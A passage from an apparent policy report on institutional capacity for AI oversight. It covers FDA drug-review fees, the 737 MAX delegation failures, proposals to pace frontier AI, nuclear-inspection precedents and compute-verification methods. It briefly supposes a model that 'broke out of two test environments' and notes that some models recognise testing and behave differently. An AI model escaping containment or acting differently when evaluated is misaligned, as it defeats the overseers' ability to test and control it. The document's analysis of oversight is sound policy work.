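| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
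| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| Standard applications approved in the first round of review | 54% (1998) | 37% (2001) |

The fees introduced money and deadlines together, so these figures can't show whether the money or the deadlines sped up the reviews. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found, across 843 applications from 1977 to 2000, that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of funding mattered much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) adds that review staff had been growing rapidly for about five years before the fees began, thanks to a larger federal budget.

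The rate of 3.3 months saved per 100 recruits cannot apply to all of them. By GAO's count, the FDA added more than 1,000 people, which at that rate would have cut 35 months from a review that took 27. Either the two counts cover different staff, or later recruits saved less time than earlier ones. But the basic finding is plausible, and it means a government could have had faster reviews without charging the companies.

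Some of the money for the improvement came from the rest of the agency. The FDA could not tell until the end of each year exactly how much public money it had spent on drug review, so it spent more than it needed to, to be sure of keeping the fees. Congress also left it to find about $250 million for pay rises between 1994 and 2001. Managers covered these costs by cutting staff elsewhere, and the FDA stopped routinely inspecting the makers of lower-risk medical devices.

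The fall in first-round approvals was another side effect of the deadline, because a reviewer could meet it by sending the company a letter listing the remaining problems, which started another round. GAO found that both the FDA and the industry acknowledged this. Reviewers were also leaving faster than comparable staff at other federal health agencies, and many skipped training to keep up with the work.

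### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

For safety reasons, companies withdrew 1.56 percent of the drugs that the FDA approved in 1993–1996 and 5.34 percent of those it approved in 1997–2000. The rate rose much less, from 3.10 to 3.47 percent, between the eight years before the fees and the eight years after. The FDA objected that each four-year period had too few withdrawals to support GAO's comparison.

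The political scientist Daniel Carpenter tested more directly whether deadlines make reviewers hurry. If they do, drugs approved just before a deadline should cause more problems later. His 2008 study found that approval was 3.4 times as likely in the last two months before the deadline as at other times, according to CTV News. The drugs approved in those months were also more likely to need a severe safety warning or leave the market.

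The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter corrected them. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after the corrections, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline (about 13) had serious safety problems, against 5 percent of 226 others (about 11). Carpenter admitted missing four or five severe warnings, enough to matter with so few cases, and said the FDA had missed many too.

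The comparison group included drugs that missed the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult to review. This weakens the objection that difficult drugs pile up near the deadline because they take longer to review, and would have caused problems anyway. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period. Their evidence from advisory committees suggests that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks.

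Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the question with what they regard as cleaner data and more explanatory variables, and found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's own staff were defending its record, but that doesn't make their corrections wrong. The safety effect remains unproven. Even so, the 2008 research team sensibly recommends in Psychiatric Times more staff and less reliance on deadlines, which they say would achieve the same speed without the added risk.

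### Dependence on industry and on the president

Fees have grown from a supplement into the main source of money for drug review. They make up 70 percent of the FDA's human drugs budget and 49 percent of the whole agency's budget (FDA, 2026). A company pays whether or not its drug succeeds, so it can't buy an approval with the fee. The more serious concern is that the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, and loses the right to charge fees if Congress doesn't renew the law.

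The latest proposal came out in August 2026 after more than a year of negotiations. It funds a return to 2025 staffing levels in drug review but cuts the programme's base revenue by about $48 million a year, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). It would also halve the application fee for companies that run an early clinical trial in the United States, which has more to do with industrial policy than with safety. Consumer groups get consultation meetings, and at one in April they asked for more transparency and for data access for independent researchers, according to FDA (2026) minutes.

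The fees also influence which tasks the FDA carries out. GAO's *FDA’s Oversight Responsibilities* (February 2026) explains that the FDA may spend drug fees on monitoring medicines after approval, but that the law allows it to spend device fees on only a narrower set of such checks. This favours getting products to market over monitoring them afterwards.

The fees also did not protect the agency's staff from the president. In March 2025 the administration announced a cut of about 3,500 posts. Between the end of June and the end of September, staffing fell by 13 percent at the FDA's drug centre and 14 percent at its centre for biological products (BioCentury, *Quantifying the exodus at FDA*). The FDA said it lost a fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*).

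Drug reviews nevertheless held steady in 2025, though with much less margin for error, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026). Evidently, an agency can lose staff for some time before its output falls. In November 2026 the FDA still had more than 1,000 vacancies and no confirmed commissioner, and drug developers were finding it harder to deal with (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026).

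A licensing agency can fall behind when it has to review products that are already on sale, as the FDA did with tobacco. The FDA gained authority over cigarettes in 2009 and over e-cigarettes in 2016. Fees pay for all of its tobacco work, but it still struggled to hire and keep reviewers. GAO cites a finding by the health department's inspector general that more than 50,000 tobacco products were still on the market in October 2022 while awaiting a decision. An agency licensing AI would face the same problem from its first day, unless the law exempted models already in use.

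### AI medical devices

The FDA has approved AI-based medical devices since 1995, though it authorised only ten in the first decade, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. In 2024 it authorised 253. The total had passed 1,250 by early 2025, as Rost notes, and reached 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most of the devices analyse medical images. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study that found little AI in many other specialties that treat large numbers of patients.

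The agency can handle these numbers because it rarely has to review a device without an earlier one to compare it with. About 96 percent of the devices on the earlier list came through a route called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. For example, a company can compare a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans with an older program that does the same. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk takes a different route, and the riskiest devices need a full application with their own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

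Software that developers keep retraining does not fit well into a system that approves one version. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and how they will affect the device's risks. For example, the maker of the brain-scan program might want to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan might require the new version to find at least 95 percent of the bleeds in a fixed set of test images without raising more false alarms. If the new version passed, the company could release it without another review. The plan would not cover retraining the program to detect tumours as well, so the company would have to return to the FDA for that change.

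As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, though it had not banned them. FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* says that the agency plans to identify devices with language-model functions in future updates, and that it encourages companies to mention such functions in their public summaries. Companies may not have applied, or may have been unable to supply convincing evidence. Many may also have avoided the need for approval, because whether software is a medical device depends on the use its maker intends for it. A company can therefore sell a general chatbot without approval even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

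Rost rates the FDA's accountability in this field as strong because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order recalls. Most of the devices are also narrow enough for its reviewers to assess. Rost acknowledges that such cases cannot show whether the FDA does well because it is a mature institution or because the AI it reviews is simple. The absence of generative devices is a reason to give the second explanation some weight.

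### How Boeing came to certify parts of its own aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for each new design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on a plan that lists the safety rules and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, for example by a calculation, a laboratory test or a flight. Someone then has to examine the evidence and formally find that the design complies.

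Federal law has long allowed the FAA to appoint private individuals to make these findings, because the agency has too few engineers to make them all. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

For decades, FAA specialists appointed individual engineers at Boeing and dealt with them directly. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA authorises a unit inside the company and the company selects and manages the unit's members. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a little over 40 staff, or one for every 35 members.

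The unit's members represented the government while working for managers who had aircraft to deliver. Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### What the FAA missed in the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner from the 1960s, with larger engines mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres the new engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically moved part of the tail to bring the nose down.

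Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. The software switched on only if two measurements agreed, the angle of the wing to the oncoming air and the force on the aircraft, and it could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the requirement for the force measurement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now relied on a single angle sensor and could act repeatedly while that sensor's reading stayed high, so one broken sensor could make it keep pushing the nose down shortly after take-off.

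The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but its key certification engineers did not, nor did the officials who decided what pilots had to learn. Those officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they believed it would operate only in extreme conditions.

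In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. Both times, a false reading from one sensor had set off MCAS, and the pilots could not keep control. The crashes killed 346 people.

#### What the inquiries found

In October 2019, an international panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The agency had received information about the system in fragments, through separate groups of officials. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit.

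In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within a few seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

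The FAA's limited capacity does not explain all of this, and the agency could fairly say that Boeing had misled it. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them. But a regulator that delegates has to expect companies to hide bad news sometimes, and some FAA staff had the crucial information but did not pass it to the colleagues who needed it.

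Lack of expertise doesn't explain everything either, because more engineers would have made little difference to some of the FAA's decisions. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

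### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It left delegation in place but strengthened the FAA's hold over it:

- The FAA now approves the individual members of a manufacturer's unit and assigns its own specialists to advise them.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the crew, including later changes to that system.
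- Before it delegates findings about a critical system, the FAA has to check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Supervisors who interfere with members of the unit can face civil penalties.

The first three changes closely match what went wrong with MCAS. The fourth is harder to enforce, because pressure may not leave a written record. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against its members.

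A month earlier, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The reform of design approval was not mainly intended to prevent manufacturing faults like this one. But accident investigators found that the FAA's weak oversight had contributed to it, because the agency had failed to make Boeing deal with repeated production problems.

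The FAA has also used its power to take work back. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX and had its own inspectors do it instead. It returned part of the task in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Alternating lets inspectors regularly compare their results with the company's.

### When can a state safely delegate?

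The FDA depends on companies for evidence almost as heavily as the FAA does, since drug makers design and pay for their own trials. The FDA can check this evidence because its reviewers receive detailed data and can repeat the analysis, and its inspectors can visit trial sites. These checks also require staff, and GAO found that the loss of investigators had already reduced inspections of clinical research and drug factories before the 2025 cuts.

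The history of both agencies suggests that delegation depends on four conditions. The state must employ people who could do a sample of the delegate's work, or it won't recognise a bad assumption. Those people must hear about changes made after the first assessment and tell each other about them. The delegate's employees must be able to report a problem to the state without risking their careers. And the state must have enough staff to take the work back for a while, because otherwise the delegate knows it will never lose the privilege. Before the crashes, the FAA did not fully meet any of these conditions for MCAS.

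A regulator doesn't need as many experts as the company it regulates. The FAA could never have matched Boeing's 1,500 representatives, and delegation would save no staff if the agency had to match them. It needed engineers who understood the few systems that could crash the aircraft and who stayed involved until the design was final.

#### How far the comparison extends to AI

Frontier AI has some advantages as a subject for this kind of oversight. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an agency could assign a permanent team to each, as the FAA does with Boeing. It can also copy a model and run it thousands of times, which nobody can do with an airliner. The differences in proof and in the speed of change are less favourable:

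| Product | What counts as proof | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Controlled trials for a stated use | The company applies again for a new use |
| AI medical device | Accuracy at a stated task, usually compared with an older device | The company releases it if an approved plan covers it, and otherwise applies again |
| Airliner | A finding of compliance for each design rule | The company must show that the changed design still complies |
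| Frontier model | No agreed standard | In the United States, the developer releases it without needing approval |

A frontier model has no single use to test it against, as Guha and colleagues warned about licensing, and no older product is known to be safe across the same range of uses. Unlike aircraft, some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

Undisclosed changes are a much worse problem when products change quickly. The FAA lost track of one piece of software in a programme that lasted more than five years. AI developers release new versions within months, and each can differ from the last in ways its developer did not plan. Change control plans could help with small updates, such as a stricter filter against requests for help with cyberattacks, where a fixed test shows whether the new version is better. They would not work for a new training run,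 because developers cannot write tests in advance for abilities they do not expect.

Delegating AI checks to private parties therefore requires more government expertise than delegating aviation checks does, at least until standards exist. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, but the government will have no equivalent of even the FAA's 40 officials to oversee them.

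The FDA's early history is an argument for licensing AI before the standards are ready. In 1960 the agency had no detailed definition of proof and only a short period in which to object, yet one sceptical reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market. A similar power over frontier models would let officials delay a release while they asked for better evidence. But the same system let thousands of drugs onto the market without proof that they worked. Kelsey's long training in medicine and pharmacology helped her see what was missing from the thalidomide application. An AI agency would need reviewers who could find similar gaps in a developer's safety tests, and superiors who would let them keep asking for evidence.

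## Pausing or pacing AI development: the strategy that asks most of institutions

The FDA and the FAA hold back a finished drug or aircraft until they have seen the evidence. To pause or pace AI development, a government would have to act earlier, while a company is still training a model or using it to build the next one. Pacing means slowing the work so that safety research can keep up.

### The proposals of 2026

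In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. The employees did not ask for a slowdown itself, and a government could grant their request with research money and a team of negotiators.

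Anthropic's chief executive asked for much more. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law. Each of its main measures needs something different from the state:

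- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using a new one internally. Officials would have to be able to tell a careful assessment from a poor one.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The state would need its own testers or people able to supervise private ones.
- Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company. Somebody other than the company should choose and pay them.
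- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen this wait.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better successors. The wait would be hard to enforce because an engineer could use the same model for a customer's product and a training experiment. Officials would need records of how employees use the model, and people who understand the work well enough to recognize false descriptions of it.

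The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Anthropic has also postponed its next large training run by six weeks. In the same model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These are medians of very wide distributions, so their relative sizes are more informative than the exact figures.

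Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far longer than the American lead over China, and would pause AI research now while trying to negotiate an international deal. Amodei's plan mainly requires a strong domestic regulator, at least at first, while Lifland's requires a treaty that two rivals can verify.

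In September the state legislators who led the writing of three AI safety laws also urged the companies to coordinate on pacing, calling such initiatives "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly (2026)). Their appeal is an admission that their own binding laws can do little about the speed of development. On 8 December a California senator introduced SB 27, which would go further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research and impose a waiting period like Amodei's. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

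Other governments have mostly issued statements. In September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want common standards, shared incident reports, and mandatory testing before release, with qualified outside experts assessing the risks. They also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds.

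The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States and China, where nearly all frontier models come from, did not sign, and neither did the UK, France, Japan or India. The signatories could require companies to test a model before selling it in signatory countries, but they could not stop a training run in Texas. Another text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, followed in November (Government.nl, 2026).

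### Stopping one training run

Of all these powers, blocking a training run would probably demand the most. Suppose an American company plans a run of 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It has 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so the run takes:

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The company's last model broke out of two test environments, and officials worry that nobody could contain a stronger one.

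To pause a training run, officials first have to know about it. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. American developers have had no comparable federal duty since Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, so officials could easily find the building, but they could not tell from the electricity bill whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. For that they would need the company's records, an evaluator inside the company or an employee willing to talk.

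Somebody would then have to judge the danger of a model that does not exist yet. The evidence would be the previous model's behaviour, the company's containment plans, and tests on partly trained versions saved during training. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of the science, but still supports the power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can check a cap with meters and accounts, which takes much less expertise than judging a model, but a cap holds back harmless projects as much as dangerous ones.

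The agency also has to be quick. A review that met the FDA's standard ten-month target for drugs would end six months after this run did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. An agency could issue a temporary stop within days and investigate afterwards, but a mistaken stop would be expensive. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 100,000 of them cost $7.2 million a day, so a 30-day stop could waste $216 million. The loss would be smaller if the company could switch the chips to other work.

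No American statute clearly provides for such an order. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic already stretched export law to cover foreigners' access to a finished model, and training a model at home is even less like an export. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would create a power to block models and override state AI laws. The European Commission argues that its rules apply from the start of a large training run, but no court has tested that reading.

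The company would certainly appeal. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that fairly describes what Anthropic went through in June. American aviation law offers a model. In an emergency, the FAA can immediately suspend an airline's certificate. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the separate National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency. The board must rule on that question within five days and on the whole case within 60. An AI version would need a board whose members could read and understand classified test results, which neither judges nor aviation investigators are trained to do.

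No government yet combines the technical judgement of Britain's AI Security Institute with the legal powers that the European Commission claims.

An older scheme, proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), would have companies pause their own work. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. The scheme has four versions, which rely respectively on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor and the law. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent agreed that leading labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The voluntary versions need little from the state beyond permission for companies to cooperate. But when a model fails a test, its developer has a strong incentive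 to dispute the result, and rivals have an equally strong incentive to keep working during the dispute.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that the many small companies building custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

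The arithmetic supports Sacks if the rules cover every developer. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company that spends $1 billion on research loses 2 percent of that budget, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue has to close. Exempting developers below a threshold solves most of this problem. SB 27 would apply only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous twelve months and have trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ operations. VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that small models are risky too, especially those people can download and customise. That may be true, but covering them would bring back the costs that Sacks describes.

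A better reply to the charge of self-interest is that Amodei has rejected two things that a company seeking protection would normally want. Under the plan, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Neither position rules out self-interest, since a slowdown would also help whichever company is ahead.

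The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) distrusts the companies for nearly the opposite reason. He suspects they will restrain themselves too little. In September, he pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay its stock market listing. He also criticizes the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can report a problem, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

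Both critics have a point about weak institutions because, as Stix warned, companies can shape the rules of an agency that depends on them for technical knowledge. Funding the agency to hire its own engineers therefore gives some protection against capture, regardless of who proposed the law.

### What nuclear inspectors have caught and missed

The body that the 21 countries want governments to consider would set standards and verify compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. The IAEA began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check that none of it has gone into bombs. The agency spends roughly €150 million a year on this, less than the American export control bureau's budget, and has about 300 inspectors to cover some 1,300 sites.

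Inspectors count and weigh material, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal microscopic particles of uranium. The agency defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

Its original access rights had a serious gap, because routine inspections covered only what a country had declared. The agency's record in five important cases reflects this:

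| Country | What it hid | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A uranium enrichment programme, partly on a site that inspectors visited regularly | Inspections after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea | How often it had separated plutonium | The IAEA's own analysis of samples in 1992 |
| Iran | An enrichment plant at Natanz | An exiled opposition group in 2002 |
| Libya | A centrifuge programme bought on the black market | Libya's admission in 2003, after talks with the US and Britain |
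| Syria | What was very probably a reactor | Foreign intelligence, before Israel bombed the site in 2007 |

The agency was good at catching false statements about places it could enter, but it often missed places it did not know about. After Iraq it drew up an Additional Protocol, now in force in about 140 countries, under which inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. In 2003 inspectors found enriched uranium in swabs from a workshop that Iran had refurbished before letting them take samples.

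The IAEA cannot punish anyone. When North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, the agency reported the refusal to the UN Security Council. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The agency has still been willing to contradict powerful members. In March 2003 it reported that it had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that some documents the United States had cited were forged. The agency was right, but the United States invaded Iraq within two weeks.

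Some of this carries over to AI. Inspectors could count advanced chips as they count uranium, provided that chip tracking works. There would still be a gap between declared and undeclared sites, and tips and intelligence would still be valuable. A treaty would also need an equivalent of the significant quantity, which is eight kilograms for plutonium. That amount still makes roughly as big a bomb as it ever did, but the AI figure would need frequent revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power.

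Nuclear inspectors can look for physical traces such as uranium dust, which stays in a building for years, but a chip that has finished a forbidden calculation looks like any other chip unless its maker built it to keep a record.

Another problem with the IAEA as a precedent is that it does not inspect the weapons programmes of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty would have to bind the two leading AI powers above all, the United States and China, and both can veto Security Council action. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. Those inspectors worked for a rival government that had strong reason to be thorough. The United States and China have made much less progress on AI. According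 to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

### Koonin's case against verification

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, believes that the nuclear comparison fails on the most important point. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders, but argues against any attempt to limit the development of more capable models worldwide. His main argument does not depend on how good the inspectors are.

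Koonin arranges technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and reactors that satellites can see. Biological weapons need less infrastructure, but a company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a country may reveal its plans by vaccinating its population before an attack. He argues that AI offers no similar signs, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather, anyone can copy the finished model in seconds, and the methods are in published papers. Hiring more inspectors will not help if nothing distinguishes a violation from ordinary business.

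One argument against a pause is that countries keep agreements only as long as they sacrifice little by complying, and limiting AI would mean giving up military advantages. On this view, authoritarian states could cheat in secret, so a treaty would mainly restrain democracies, which would mostly comply in the open. Another argument is that AI has so many good uses, from diagnosing cancer to improving crop yields, that voters would not accept limits for long.

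Koonin's detection argument is much stronger for small models than for frontier ones. He writes that a bedroom can be a laboratory and that a credit card and a cloud account are enough. On one chip of the kind in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 32,000 years. A thousand rented chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 116 days, so a group could pass the EU's threshold without building anything. But a company at the frontier needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings with their own substations. Moving abroad to escape supervision, which Koonin suggests such a company could do, would also be hard, because the chips would need power, buildings and in many cases an export licence.

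Koonin's case gets stronger over time, though. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Verification of this kind can therefore only delay the spread of a capability. That may be enough for Amodei, who wants a year or two, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants decades.

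The argument about benefits is weaker against pacing than against a ban. Under SB 27's waiting period, a company could still sell its new model to hospitals and farmers from the first day. The argument about self-interest is harder to answer. Good verification can reassure a country that fears its rival is cheating, but it gives a country that wants to win no reason to comply.

Koonin's programme includes a narrow version of what he criticises. He wants American labs to keep detailed records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body, which could require them to fix problems before a crisis. He also favours research into how models work, defences against AI-enabled attacks, and agreements on narrow subjects such as AI for designing biological weapons. The domestic part would need much the same kind of engineers as Amodei's plan. Koonin also warns that badly designed record-keeping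 turns into "compliance theater".

### Technical ways to verify an agreement

Researchers have been trying to give computing the traces that it lacks. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method with three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training, a short code that would change if the model's weights changed.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each large run, including the data and saved versions of the model.
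3. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that each fingerprint matches a declared run. They also repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the record is genuine.

Random checks work well here because a large secret run must use many chips. If a share f of a country's registered chips is working on it, and each of those chips holds a telltale fingerprint, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one is:

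1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of a country's chips are used to break the rules, inspectors who sample 60 have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If the share is 0.5 percent, they need to sample about 600 for the same chance. Inspectors would read the chips instead of watching the building, which answers Koonin's claim that a training run is indistinguishable from a weather forecast.

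This method works only for registered chips, and only if nobody can forge the fingerprints. A state with a secret stock of chips could train outside the system, much as Iraq enriched uranium outside its declared programme. Repeating a training run also doesn't give exactly the same results, so inspectors need to know how large a difference can occur without cheating.

In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of checks on whether states follow rules for computing that involves thousands of advanced chips. One layer is security features inside the chips, two are separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. If one layer fails or a state evades it, the others may still catch the violation. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance, but that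 much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced a serious attempt to defeat it.

The number of inspectors is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At the IAEA's ratio of staff to sites, 200 large data centres would need fewer than 50 people. AI inspectors would need rarer skills, and governments would have to trust them near models worth billions of dollars. Recruiting them would still take less time than designing the devices, letting rival states' engineers try to defeat them, and installing them in chips already in use. Governments that want the option of a verified slowdown would have to pay for that work years before they know whether they will use it. The signatories of the July letter essentially asked the United States to do this.

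## How institutional capacity is measured

A government that wants to license AI models, or to keep the option of a verified slowdown, first has to know what its institutions can do. Researchers measure this with general indices of state capacity, indices of readiness for AI, records of whether agencies carried out their duties, and structured ratings of particular institutions. The indices cover nearly every country but provide little information about any one agency, while the records and ratings assess AI institutions directly and cover only a few of them.

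### Indices of whole states

One of the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators is a government effectiveness score. Rost notes that the indicators combine perceptions from dozens of sources. The score reflects what experts, businesses and households think of a country's public services, its civil service and how it makes and carries out policy. Few of these respondents will have dealt with an AI regulator, and some may rate a government highly only because the economy is growing.

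The political scientists Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions* (2021), built a broader measure. It covers extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order and defending territory) and administrative capacity (making and carrying out policy). Nobody can observe capacity directly, so they estimate it from 21 indicators, which Hanson and Sigman, in *The State Capacity Dataset*, document. In simplified form, the model for each indicator is:

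indicator = a + b × capacity + error

If tax revenue and ratings of the civil service tend to rise and fall together, the model treats their shared variation as capacity. An indicator that follows the others closely gets a large b and counts for more.

*The Lay of the Land* (Brambor et al.) points out that scholars often infer capacity from policy results, such as vaccination rates, and cites an earlier version of Hanson and Sigman's measure as an example. The reasoning becomes circular when someone uses the measure to explain the same results. If a country's capacity score rose because it had few AI accidents, the score could not help to show whether capacity prevents accidents.

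The version in the University of Gothenburg's QoG catalogue entry, *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, covers 170 countries but ends in 2015, before the EU AI Office or the testing institutes in London and Washington existed. Even an updated version would give the United States a single score covering both the FDA and the federal AI testing centre.

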